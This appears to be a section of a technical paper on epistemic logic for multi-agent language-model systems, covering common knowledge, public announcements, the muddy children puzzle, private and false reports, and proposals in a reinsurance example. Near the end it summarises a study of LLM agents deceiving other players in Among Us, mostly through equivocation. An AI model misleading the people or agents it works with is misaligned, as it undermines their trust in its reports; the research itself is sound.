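Eφ means "everyone knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge of φ requires Eφ, E²φ and every further level.

Nobody can check infinitely many levels one by one, but the model makes this unnecessary. Consider the chains of worlds that start at the actual world, where each step leads to a world that some agent cannot tell apart from the one before. Different steps may involve different agents. A sentence is common knowledge if it is true in every world that these chains reach.

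At the start, a single step for Pricing leads from the actual world to a low-hazard world. Hazard's announcement removes all low-hazard worlds, so no chain of any length can reach one. This is why announcing a plain fact makes it common knowledge.

Now suppose that Hazard sends Pricing and Capital separate messages, and neither knows about the other's. Everyone knows that the hazard is high. But Pricing still has to allow for a world in which Capital has heard nothing, and in that world Capital would consider a low hazard possible. Two steps therefore lead to a low-hazard world, and E² fails. Pricing might raise the rate to 6 percent and still worry that Capital, unaware of the danger, will take a 30 percent share. Sending both messages again under the same conditions wouldn't help, because Pricing's uncertainty is about what Capital has received. (Private messages need a richer model than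 deletion provides.)

For a state report to work as a public announcement, the software must copy it to every agent, and the agents must know that it does this and know that the others know. Halpern and Moses say such knowledge can come from being present together at an event or from belonging to a community with shared conventions, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means. A designer can set up a shared convention by giving every agent the same standing instruction, which says that all state reports go to everyone and that all agents have this instruction. Halpern and Moses also note that the levels of knowledge coincide when processors share one memory and their knowledge is based on its contents. A shared log that every agent always reads would come close to this.

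Dong writes that state reports contribute to "shared or common knowledge", which treats the two as the same, but agents can all know something without knowing that the others know it. The difference matters for Dong's governance agent, which starts corrections "whenever inconsistencies become common knowledge". Read literally, that condition would keep the agent from correcting an error that all the others had noticed privately. Dong probably means something weaker, and a designer would do better to start the correction as soon as any one agent has noticed the error.

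### Announcing what everyone already knows

If every agent already knows a fact, announcing it looks pointless. The muddy children puzzle shows that it need not be.

Three children all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not its own. Their father says, "At least one of you has a muddy forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows that its own forehead is muddy, and the children answer truthfully and at the same time. Each child sees two muddy foreheads, so each already knew what the father said. Each also knew that the others knew it, because it could tell that each of them sees one of those two foreheads.

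There are eight possible worlds, which we can write with one letter per child, m for muddy and c for clean. The actual world is mmm.

| What everyone hears | Worlds it deletes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Father: at least one is muddy | ccc | 7 |
| First round: no child knows | mcc, cmc, ccm | 4 |
| Second round: no child knows | mmc, mcm, cmm | 1 |
| Third round: all three know | none | 1 |

In the world mcc, the first child would see two clean foreheads and, having heard the father, would know that its own was muddy. No child claims to know in the first round, so mcc is not the actual world, and the same reasoning rules out cmc and ccm. In mmc, the first child would see one muddy and one clean forehead, which fits only mmc and cmc. Since cmc was ruled out in the first round, the child would know in the second that it was muddy. Again no child claims to know, which rules out mmc and,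 by the same reasoning, mcm and cmm. Only mmm is left, so in the third round all three children answer yes.

Without the father's statement, the children would never work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. For any given child, each of the eight worlds has a counterpart that differs only in the mud on that child's forehead, and the child can't tell the two apart. "No child knows" is therefore true in all eight worlds, so it rules out none of them, however often the children say it.

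The father's statement deletes only ccc, a world that no child considered possible. But the first child considered cmm possible. In cmm, the second child would consider ccm possible, and in ccm the third child would consider ccc possible. That chain has three steps, so E and E² held before the father spoke but E³ did not. *Common knowledge revisited* observes that the children need only E³ to solve the puzzle. A public statement supplies every level at once. Halpern and Moses point out that the information would not have helped if the father had told each child separately and in secret.

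FIPA's precondition for *inform* would have stopped the father from speaking, since he could see that the children already knew. The same mistake is easy to make in newer software. If all three reinsurance agents have separately read the same storm warning, a program designed to reduce message traffic might suppress Hazard's report as redundant, and Capital would then not know that Pricing knew about the storm.

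### Reports that make themselves false

Capital tells Pricing, "The buffer is thin and you do not know it." The message is true when Capital sends it. The announcement deletes the worlds where the buffer is ample, so Pricing now knows that the buffer is thin, and the second half of the message is now false.

The sentence is t ∧ ¬Kᵢt, where t stands for "the buffer is thin" and i for Pricing. Pricing can never know it, whoever sends it. To know it, Pricing would have to know both that the buffer is thin and that it does not know this. Since agents only know true things, Pricing would then both know and not know that the buffer is thin. Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, traces the problem to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p".

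Logicians call a sentence successful if announcing it when it is true always leaves it true, and self-refuting if doing so always makes it false. Plain facts are successful, and *True Lies* (2016) lists "a does not know p" as successful too. Each half of Capital's sentence is therefore successful on its own, but the combination is self-refuting. Joining two successful sentences with "or" can also produce an unsuccessful one, according to *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012). This means software can't approve a report by checking each part separately.

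A report can change what the receiver knows about a fact without asserting that fact. In one of Plaza's examples, agent 1 tells agent 2, "I know that you do not know whether p is true." There are three possible worlds, and p is true only in the actual one. Agent 2 cannot tell the actual world from the second world. Agent 1 cannot tell the second world from the third, where agent 2 would know that p is false. Agent 1 can therefore be sure of agent 2's ignorance only in the actual world. When agent 2 hears the statement, it can work out which world it is in and learn that p is true.

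These sentences cause trouble when software resends a message after failing to get an acknowledgement. A second copy of "the hazard is high" changes nothing, but a second copy of "the buffer is thin and you do not know it" is false when it arrives. Yamada analyzes such cases with a variant of the logic in which agents stop considering certain worlds, but those worlds remain in the model. After the second copy, Pricing considers no world possible, so by the definition of knowledge it "knows" every sentence, including contradictions.

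Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, proves that successful sentences stay true however often agents repeat them, while some self-refuting sentences become true again on a later repetition. Discarding exact duplicates is not a general solution either. The children's "no child knows" deleted three worlds in the first round and three different ones in the second. If a filter had dropped the second message as a duplicate, the children would never have reached the answer.

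### When the order of reports matters

Hazard and Capital could have sent their reports in the opposite order and ended with the same single world. An announcement changes what agents know but not the plain facts, so two reports of plain facts delete the same worlds in either order. One combined report, "the hazard is high and the buffer is thin", would also have had the same result.

Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, gives the exact condition under which agents can swap or combine two announcements in this way. Both of these sentences must be true in every world of every model:

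- φ → (ψ ↔ [φ]ψ)
- ψ → (φ ↔ [ψ]φ)

In words, announcing φ must never change whether ψ is true, and announcing ψ must never change whether φ is true.

Reports about knowledge often fail this test. Suppose Pricing sends everyone the status message "I do not know the hazard level", and Hazard then reports that the hazard is high. In that order, the status message is true in all four worlds, so it deletes none, and Hazard's report then leaves two. If a network delay reverses the messages, Pricing already knows the level when the status message arrives. The message is now false in both remaining worlds, and a program that followed the rule mechanically would delete them. Yamada's example of a pair that cannot be swapped is "p" and "i knows p", because the second may become true only after i hears the first.

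Sometimes agents can swap the order of two reports without changing the result, but can't make them at the same time without changing it. In Plaza's version of the puzzle, the children speak in turn. After the father's statement, the first child says that it doesn't know whether it is muddy, which deletes mcc (the world where only the first child is muddy). The second child then says the same, which deletes cmc and mmc. The third child is muddy in all four remaining worlds, so it knows its own state. The same four worlds remain if the first two children speak in the opposite order. But if they speak at the same time, they delete only mcc and cmc. Because mmc remains, a third child who sees two muddy foreheads still can't tell whether it is muddy.

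When the children take turns, the second speaker's report of ignorance is more informative because the second speaker has already heard the first and still doesn't know. Similarly, if two agents report ignorance in the same one of Dong's rounds, the others may learn less than if the two had reported in successive rounds.

A single announcement can always replace two successive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) replaces φ followed by ψ with "φ is true and, after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". For plain facts, this reduces to "φ and ψ".

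Order also matters because announcements can only delete worlds. As Yamada notes, no later announcement can restore the worlds an earlier one removed. If Hazard has mistakenly reported a low hazard, a second report of a high hazard won't bring back the high-hazard worlds. The agents need some other way to revise their beliefs.

### What a state report should contain

The safest rule is that state reports contain only plain facts about the world, taken from a fixed vocabulary. Agents can then receive true reports in any order and more than once without harm. Dong's examples, such as contract terms, storm model results and capital positions, all fit this rule.

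Agents should date the facts they report. Public announcement logic assumes that the world doesn't change while the agents talk, but a reinsurer's capital buffer shrinks when it signs another contract. "The buffer is thin" may become false within a day, but adding the time, as in "the buffer was thin at noon on Tuesday", keeps the report true.

A looser rule would admit some reports about knowledge. Yamada's paper on announcements as operators proves that a sentence survives every possible announcement exactly when it is equivalent to one built from plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and "agent i knows that". The proof uses a very weak logic that doesn't assume that knowledge is always true. Such sentences survive because an agent knows something when it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, and deleting some of those worlds cannot introduce an exception.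 "Pricing knows that the hazard is high" is therefore safe to keep on record once it is true, although it may be false if it arrives too early.

This looser rule still excludes "I do not know", which is a serious loss. The children solve their puzzle almost entirely with such statements, and Pricing's ignorance of the hazard should prompt Hazard to report it.

One solution is to number the steps of the exchange and attach the number to each claim about knowledge. On Plaza's account, when someone makes a statement, it is common knowledge at the next moment that the speaker knew it when speaking. "At step 3, Pricing did not know the hazard level" is a claim about the past, so no later report can make it false. The receiving program has to check the claim against the worlds that were possible at step 3, then delete from its current list any world in which the claim fails. It must also treat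 the same words with a different step number as a new message. A designer could give these reports their own subtype and keep the ordinary state report for plain facts with a date.

Separating reports of plain facts from reports of ignorance also saves computation. A model with 20 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a million worlds, and the number doubles with each further fact. A program may have to work through those worlds to interpret a report of ignorance, but it can handle reports of plain facts by keeping a list.

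## When a report is private, late or false

A public announcement rests on three assumptions: every agent sees every other agent receive the message, the message arrives at once, and it is true and everyone believes it. Any of these can fail in ordinary software. Hazard may send its report only to Capital, the report may reach Pricing after Pricing has set the rate, or the storm models may be wrong.

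### Telling one agent

Dong says that state reports act as public announcements, but the model also has a directed graph that sets which agents may send messages to which. In Dong's case study, the hazard agent shares its loss distributions with the pricing, capital and portfolio agents. The governance agent is not listed as a recipient, although it has to check the others' work for contradictions.

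Suppose Hazard tells only Capital that the hazard is high, and Pricing has no idea that they have spoken. A program can't just delete the low-hazard worlds, because Pricing still considers them possible, but it can't leave the model unchanged either, because Capital doesn't. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, handle such cases by treating the message itself as something agents can be uncertain about. Logicians now call the resulting structure an action model. It lists the events that might be taking place, the condition under which each can happen, and the events that each agent considers possible when it does. Here there are two:

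- *Tell*: Hazard tells Capital that the hazard is high. This can happen only if the hazard is high.
- *Nothing*: nobody sends anything. This can happen in any world.

When *tell* happens, Hazard and Capital know it, but Pricing believes that *nothing* happened. The update pairs each world with each event that can happen in it. An agent considers a pair possible if it considers both the world and the event possible. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) puts this the other way round, saying that an agent can tell two pairs apart only if it could already tell the worlds apart or can tell the events apart.

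*Tell* goes with the two high-hazard worlds and *nothing* goes with all four, so the new model has six worlds.

| Agent | Worlds it considers possible | What it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The two high-hazard worlds with *tell* | The hazard is high, and Capital knows both facts |
| Capital | High hazard, thin buffer, with *tell* | Both facts |
| Pricing | All four original worlds with *nothing* | Neither fact, and that Capital doesn't know the hazard |

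Pricing's belief about Capital is false, so the actual world is no longer among those Pricing considers possible. It is therefore wrong to say that Pricing "knows" this about Capital. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, even if the actual world is not one of them.

This false belief can affect the contract. If Capital takes only a 10 percent share, Pricing will assume that Capital chose it without knowing the hazard, so it will not take the small share as a warning. The problem gets worse if Capital then tells everyone, "I know the hazard level." The statement is true, but it is false in all four worlds that Pricing considers possible. Pricing therefore deletes all four and, with no worlds left, believes every sentence, including contradictions.

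Baltag and colleagues get the same result with three children, two of them muddy. The clean child falls asleep while the other two tell each other that they don't know whether they are muddy, and from this each works out that it is muddy. When the clean child wakes, the model has twelve worlds, but she considers only the same two possible as before her nap. The muddy children then announce that they know whether they are muddy, which leaves her with no possible world. Baltag and colleagues note that a real child would suspect cheating or a miscalculation, but they don't model that reaction.

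In a variant, the child only pretends to sleep and suspects that the others have spoken. Her suspicion keeps the actual world among those she considers possible. A designer can give Pricing the same protection by telling all the agents that Hazard sometimes reports privately to Capital. The action model then needs a third event, in which Hazard tells Capital that the hazard is low. The designer can also let Pricing see that a hazard report went to Capital, but not its contents.

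| What Pricing can observe | Worlds in the model | Worlds Pricing considers possible | What Pricing believes about Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it rules out private reports | 6 | 4, all of them wrong | It doesn't know the hazard |
| Nothing, but it knows that private reports are possible | 8 | 8 | It may know the hazard |
| Sender, receiver and subject, but not the content | 4 | 4 | It knows the hazard |

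If Pricing knows that private reports are possible, then when Capital says "I know the hazard level", Pricing rules out only the four worlds in which no report was sent, and learns that it can ask Capital. Showing everyone the sender, receiver and subject of each message is simpler still, and keeps the hazard data confidential without giving Pricing any false beliefs.

*Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (2024) points out that these updates can make the models grow exponentially over many messages. If Hazard secretly sends Capital the same report three times, the model grows from 4 worlds to 6, then 10, then 18, although nobody learns anything new from the second and third copies. The paper proposes a form of update that gives equivalent results with smaller models.

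### When a shared log makes a report public

Hazard could instead post its report on a log that every agent can open. Whether this makes the report public depends on who reads it. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025), in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages*, treat sending a message and reading it as separate events. They compare the messages to podcast episodes that three friends play in order, each in their own time. After Alice hears the first episode, she can't tell whether Bob heard it before her, heard it after her, or hasn't heard it yet.

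Now suppose that Capital has read Hazard's entry and Pricing has not. Capital similarly considers three histories possible. Pricing considers only one, in which nobody has posted anything, so Pricing learns no more from the unread entry than from a secret message. Even after Pricing reads it, Capital has to consider it possible that Pricing hasn't. Everyone then knows that the hazard is high, but Capital doesn't know that everyone knows.

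In the logic, agents never suspect that there are messages they haven't read. Real logs can improve on this a little if the software numbers the entries and displays the latest number. Pricing can then see that it is three entries behind and that the others may know more than it does.

Reports in the log are fully public if the software adds every new entry to every agent's prompt before any agent takes its next turn, and all the agents know that it does so. This would suit Dong's implementation, which already keeps each agent's message history in its prompt. One agent in Dong's implementation also maintains an audit log, but that log is for people to inspect decisions afterwards, and the other agents learn nothing from it unless they read it.

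Agents can also miss entries in a log if they have to decide for themselves when to open it, or if the software cuts old entries to shorten a prompt. The software can guarantee that an entry reaches the prompt, but the language model may still overlook it.

Separating sending from reading also makes the logic harder to compute with. Before anyone has posted anything, a program can translate each sentence about later posts and readings into one about what the agents know now, much as it can for public announcements. This translation isn't available once a conversation is under way, though Balbiani and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for that case.

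### The coordinated attack problem

Messages that may get lost cause more trouble than messages that are only read late. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from a 1978 paper by Jim Gray.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn. The trip takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or be captured.

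Suppose the messenger reaches B. A doesn't know this, and B would not attack without the message, so A won't attack without a reply. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether it has arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A would therefore have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

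No other exchange of messages can solve this. Suppose some protocol let the generals attack together, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. It can't be zero, because they start with no plan. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general would attack too. They would then be attacking after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

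Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge that both are attacking. They also prove a more general theorem about systems where communication is not guaranteed, meaning that it is always possible that no further messages will arrive, and an agent that hears nothing can't rule out that none of its own messages arrived. In such a system, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages getting through. With a shared clock, it can still become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but Hazard can't make the hazard level common knowledge by sending messages.

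The same holds if every message is sure to arrive but there is no limit on how long it takes. Even a limit may not be enough. Suppose messages from Hazard to Capital arrive either instantly or after exactly one second. One second after sending a report, Hazard knows that Capital has it. But Capital can't tell whether the report arrived instantly or late, so it has to wait one second after receiving it, which may be two seconds after Hazard sent it, to be sure that Hazard knows. Each extra round of "Hazard knows that Capital knows" takes another second, so the report never becomes common knowledge. If the two agents share a clock, Hazard can avoid this by writing "sent at noon" in the report. One second after noon, both know that the report must have arrived, and it becomes common knowledge that Hazard sent it.

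### Making do with less

Halpern and Moses prove that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain common knowledge, because there is always some uncertainty about exactly when a processor starts or a message arrives. They note that this applies to people too. The father in the muddy children puzzle can't be sure that all the children take in his words at the same instant.

Taken literally, this would mean that no state report is ever a public announcement. Fortunately, most joint work doesn't require the agents to act at the same instant. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' trouble to needing common knowledge for their task and being unable to gain it. A designer can therefore improve message delivery or choose a task that requires less than common knowledge.

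Halpern and Moses define several weaker states for such tasks. They start from the observation that common knowledge of φ satisfies the equation

X ↔ E(φ ∧ X)

In words, the group is in state X exactly when everyone knows both that φ is true and that the group is in state X. Common knowledge is the weakest state that satisfies this equation. The substitutes in the table replace E, "everyone knows now", with a looser condition.

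| Substitute | What replaces "everyone knows now" | Delivery that is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Everyone knows at some moment within the same interval of ε seconds | A broadcast that reaches all agents within ε seconds of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone knows at some time | A broadcast that reaches everyone sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows when its own clock shows time T | A broadcast with a known deadline, and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount |

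Timestamped common knowledge suits Dong's agents best, because they exchange messages in synchronous rounds. The "time" can be the start of a round, such as round 3, even if the agents reach it at slightly different moments. Halpern and Moses suggest using phases as times in this way for any protocol that works in phases. Dong's state reports can count as public for this purpose if they go to every agent and no agent starts a round before it has all the messages from the previous one.

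These substitutes still depend on messages arriving. If messages can vanish, no protocol can even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But the generals can make failure very unlikely by sending several messengers. If each messenger independently has a 90 percent chance of getting through and A sends five, the chance that B hears nothing is 1 in 100,000.

A simpler solution for the reinsurance contract is to have Pricing and Capital send their choices to one program, which signs the contract only when it has received both. A lost message can then delay the contract, but it can't leave Capital committed to a 30 percent share at a rate it didn't expect.

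### When the report is wrong

Now suppose every message arrives promptly and in public, but Hazard's storm models are wrong and it reports a low hazard. Deleting the high-hazard worlds removes the actual world. A correction can't restore it and would delete the low-hazard worlds as well, leaving none.

Public announcement logic was not designed for false announcements. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) compares the logic's announcer to a benevolent god whom nobody questions, then adds a devil who only tells lies. Its "believed public announcement" models these lies by keeping every world in the model but making each agent stop considering the worlds in which the announcement is false. The model can then represent a high hazard that Pricing believes is low.

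In that logic, the audience includes every agent, so Hazard would have to believe its own lie. An action model can separate the liar from the audience by using two events. In one, Hazard truthfully reports a low hazard, and in the other, it reports a low hazard when the hazard is high. Hazard can tell the events apart, while Capital and Pricing always assume the report is truthful. Pairing events with worlds again gives four worlds. In the actual world, Hazard knows the hazard is high, Capital and Pricing believe it is low, and Hazard knows it has fooled them.

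Neither approach helps misled agents correct their beliefs. If Capital later sees proof that the hazard is high, it has already discarded every possible world in which that is true. An agent that may have to revise its beliefs needs to keep the worlds it has rejected.

One way to do this is to rank the worlds by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When a report arrives, the agent moves all the worlds where the report is true above all those where it is false, and keeps the order within each group.

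| Report | Pricing's worlds, most plausible first | What Pricing believes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | All four equal | Neither fact |
| "The hazard is low" (wrong) | Both low-hazard worlds, then both high-hazard worlds | Low hazard |
| "The buffer is thin" | Low and thin, high and thin, low and ample, high and ample | Low hazard, thin buffer |
| "The hazard is high" (correction) | High and thin, high and ample, low and thin, low and ample | High hazard, thin buffer |

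After the correction, Pricing has the right answer and has kept what Capital told it about the buffer. But this rule always ranks the latest report highest. If Hazard had been right the first time and wrong the second, Pricing would have replaced a true belief with a false one. The ranking also doesn't record how reliable each report is.

### Weighing reports by reliability

An agent can use probabilities to account for a report's reliability. Suppose that 30 percent of contracts like this one have a high hazard, and that Hazard's reports are right nine times in ten, whichever level is correct. Out of 1,000 contracts, 300 have a high hazard, and Hazard correctly reports 270 of them as high. It also wrongly reports 70 of the other 700 as high. Of these 340 reports of a high hazard, 270 are right, so receiving one should raise Pricing's belief in a high hazard from 30 to 79 percent.

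Suppose a second reporter is equally reliable and makes its errors independently of the first. It will also report a high hazard for 243 of the 270 contracts and 7 of the 70. When both report a high hazard, they are right 243 times out of 250, which brings Pricing's belief to 97 percent. If the second reporter says "low" instead, Pricing should go back to 30 percent, because conflicting reports from equally reliable reporters cancel out.

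A public announcement is the extreme case, in which the reporter is never wrong. After it, Pricing assigns zero probability to a low hazard, and under the ordinary rules of probability no later evidence can raise that. A designer who wants Pricing to recover from a false report should never let it treat a report as certain.

The reports' independence matters as much as their accuracy. A second report that only repeats the first adds nothing, so Pricing's belief should stay at 79 percent. If the second reporter copies the first reporter half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, two matching reports justify a belief of about 87 percent.

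Language-model agents can easily produce copies that look like independent reports. In Dong's experiments, every agent runs on the same foundation model, so two agents that read the same ambiguous clause may well misread it in the same way. None of Dong's five performance measures covers how often this happens. Two agents can also quote the same storm simulation, in which case Pricing would receive two messages based on a single piece of evidence.

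A state report should include its sender, date and source, such as the number of the simulation run. Software can then count all reports from the same run as one. If someone finds an error in the run, the software can remove every report based on that run and recompute its conclusions from the rest. Tendencies that agents share because they use the same underlying model are harder to trace, but a designer can reduce their effect by getting the second opinion from a different model or a simple calculation.

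The reliability figure also has to be estimated. Capital's reports are fairly easy to score against the accounts, but Hazard's are harder because one quiet season doesn't show that a report of high hazard was wrong.

### How language models update on announcements

All these calculations assume that the receiving agent draws the right conclusions. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tests whether language models can do this, using 1,400 variants of the muddy children puzzle. Each puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. It reads the opening announcement, what its character can see and how the agents answered in earlier rounds, then answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether its character has the hidden property. The question always comes in the first round when the character has enough information to decide, so "I don't know" is never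 correct.

The puzzles use three classic stories and four new ones, including one about gymnasts who don't know whether they have reached an Olympic final. In half the puzzles, each agent sees everyone except itself, and in the other half, each sees a random selection of the agents. Five of the nine models scored close to chance on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The table gives the other four models' scores, averaged over the "Yes" and "No" cases, with 1 as a perfect score.

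| Model | Full view, classic stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, classic stories | Partial view, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference when the agents could see everyone else, but all four models did much worse with partial views. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognise a familiar type of puzzle instead of working through what each agent knows. With full views, a short formula gives the round in which each agent finds out, but with partial views the solver must eliminate possible worlds step by step.

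The drop fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the puzzles with partial views are also harder. The scores may exaggerate how often models reach false conclusions. GPT-5-nano's 0.08 is far below what random "Yes" or "No" guesses would score, so it probably often answered "I don't know", which is a safer mistake. The prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, which disadvantages any model that doesn't reason before it writes. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 was among the five models near chance. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do.

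The partial-view puzzles are closer to the reinsurance task, where each agent has different information. Designers can use a program for this reasoning instead of relying on the model. Gabay and colleagues generated the correct answers with a short program that eliminates possible worlds. Ten agents with one yes-or-no property each give at most 1,024 worlds to check. A similar program could track what each reinsurance agent knows and add the result to that agent's prompt.

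These puzzles contain no private messages, false reports or changes of mind. The evidence on misleading reports comes from *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, in which agents running on Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of Among Us. Each game had four to eight players, most of them crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors win by secretly killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. Another model, Gemini, classified what the players said in meetings.

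About 98 percent of utterances were directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room. Impostors made more factual claims than crewmates, but these were only 1.7 percent of what they said. Of the utterances that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2 percent were equivocation, meaning vague statements that mislead without being false, while 2.2 percent were falsehoods and 0.7 percent were concealment. Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

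These figures need some caution. Two human coders agreed on the type of deception in only 73 percent of a sample of 50 utterances, although Gemini agreed with human judgements in 86 percent. The study also found equivocation among crewmates, who have no role to hide, so some of the equivocation it counted may be ordinary vagueness. Concealment may be more common than the figures suggest, since omissions are hard to spot in the words of a message. The study measured what one fairly weak model said, rather than how its listeners' beliefs changed.

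Still, if misleading agents tend to be vague rather than lie, a strict format for state reports could help. An impostor in the study might say that it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. A hazard report that must contain either "low" or "high" rules out such an answer. If the protocol also requires a report in every round, a misleading agent must either send a false value, which others may be able to check against the storm data, or send nothing, which the software can detect immediately.

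## Proposals and critiques

Even when Pricing and Capital agree on every fact, they have nine joint actions to choose from, and state reports don't determine which one to take. One agent has to propose a joint action, and the other needs a way to object.

### What a proposal announces

Pricing might send Capital the proposal "6 percent, with a 10 percent share", meaning the joint action (6, 10). Because Pricing sets only the rate, it is offering to set the rate at 6 percent and asking Capital for the 10 percent share. Several other messages about the same terms look similar but can fail in different ways.

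| Message | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "The rate will end up at 6 percent" | It is false if the rate ends up at 5 percent |
| Promise | "I will set 6 percent, whatever share you take" | Pricing breaks it by setting 5 percent |
| Request | "Please take a 10 percent share" | Capital declines, and Pricing owes nothing either way |
| Proposal | "Let's sign at 6 percent with a 10 percent share" | Capital declines, and nobody has stated a falsehood or broken a promise |
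| Acceptance | "Agreed" | It has no effect unless a proposal is open |

Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, define a proposal broadly as a solution to the agents' problem. It may be complete, like (6, 10), or partial, like "6 percent" with the share left open. It may also offer several solutions or depend on a condition.

"Let's sign at 6 percent" is neither true nor false in any world, so a program can't treat it like a state report and delete the worlds where it is false. (FIPA's *propose* avoids this by turning the offer into a statement about what the sender will intend.) The group can learn that Pricing is offering (6, 10), which becomes true when Pricing sends the message, as every receiver can see. The offer doesn't imply that the rate will be 6 percent, or even that Pricing likes these terms best. Dong describes proposals as "publicly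 observable intentions", which is a little too strong for an opening offer that Pricing expects to revise.

Capital learns nothing about the hazard just from hearing that Pricing has made an offer, but it can if it knows when Pricing makes such offers. Suppose Hazard may have sent Pricing a private report, and Capital can't tell whether it has. There are now eight possible worlds, because there are two possibilities each for the hazard, the buffer and whether the report was sent. Suppose also that all the agents know Pricing offers 6 percent if and only if it knows the hazard is high.

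Pricing offers 6 percent, which it would do only if it knew that the hazard was high. It can know this only in the two worlds where the hazard is high and Hazard has reported it, so the offer rules out the other six. Capital already knows that the buffer is thin, so only one world remains possible for it, and it learns the hazard level without receiving a state report. If Pricing had offered 5 percent, six worlds would have remained, including three that Capital would consider possible, and Capital still wouldn't know the hazard level.

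What Capital can infer depends as much on Pricing's rule for choosing offers as on the offer itself. If Pricing offered 6 percent only when it knew the hazard was high, but sometimes offered 5 percent in that case too, Capital could still infer from 6 percent that the hazard was high, but could not tell from 5 percent whether it was. If Pricing also asked for 6 percent whenever it hoped for a better price, Capital could infer very little from either offer.

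Offers can therefore reveal confidential data. A designer might send hazard reports only to Pricing to keep them from the other agents, but anyone who knows how Pricing sets its rates can infer the hazard from its offers. Withdrawing the 6 percent offer doesn't help, because Capital still knows why Pricing made it.

### When to believe a stated intention

Capital may have to choose its share before Pricing sets the rate, relying on Pricing's statement that the rate will be 6 percent. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, study messages like this, which cost nothing to send, don't bind the sender and can't be verified by the listener. They ask two things about a statement of intention:

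- Is it self-committing? If the listener believes it, does the speaker then have a reason to carry it out?
- Is it self-signalling? Does the speaker want the listener to believe it only if it is true?

When two friends want to eat together and one announces which restaurant she is going to, the answer to both questions is yes. She gains nothing by sending her friend to the wrong place.

One of the two conditions can hold without the other, as in a game about hunting. Artemis and Calliope each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. They can only catch a stag together. Either can catch rabbits alone, but does slightly better if the other isn't hunting them too. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff and then Calliope's.

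| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes this, she will hunt stag too, and Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the statement is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if Artemis planned to hunt rabbits. She would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits too.

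The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a statement conveys nothing. Calliope has good reason to be careful, because stag is her better choice only if she puts the chance of Artemis joining her above 7 in 8. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talking would help a good deal. Experiments with people support their view, including one in *Pre-Play Communications And Credibility* that Charness designed to test Aumann's conjecture.

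Proposals can have the same weakness. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, one of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both expect any cheating to end the arrangement, each has a reason to stick to it. But the first firm would like its rival to cut output even if it does not intend to cut its own.

A recorded commitment can make an announcement more credible than a bare statement. Suppose Artemis has to pay a fine if she announces stag and then hunts rabbits. She gets at most 8 minus the fine by lying, but she can get 7 by honestly announcing rabbits. Any fine above 1 therefore makes lying the worse option, so Calliope has more reason to believe her when she announces stag.

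Dong's agents need fines less because they share one reward. When two agents have identical payoffs and the listener responds as well as it can to what it believes, the speaker can't gain by misleading it. The listener's best response to the truth also gives the speaker the best outcome, given what the speaker is going to do. But a shared reward does not make every intention self-committing. Pricing might honestly announce 5 percent, and Capital might respond with a 10 percent share, at which 6 percent would score higher, so Pricing would have a reason to switch to 6 percent. If a designer instead scores Pricing on premiums and Capital on solvency, their payoffs differ, and an agent may again gain by misleading the other.

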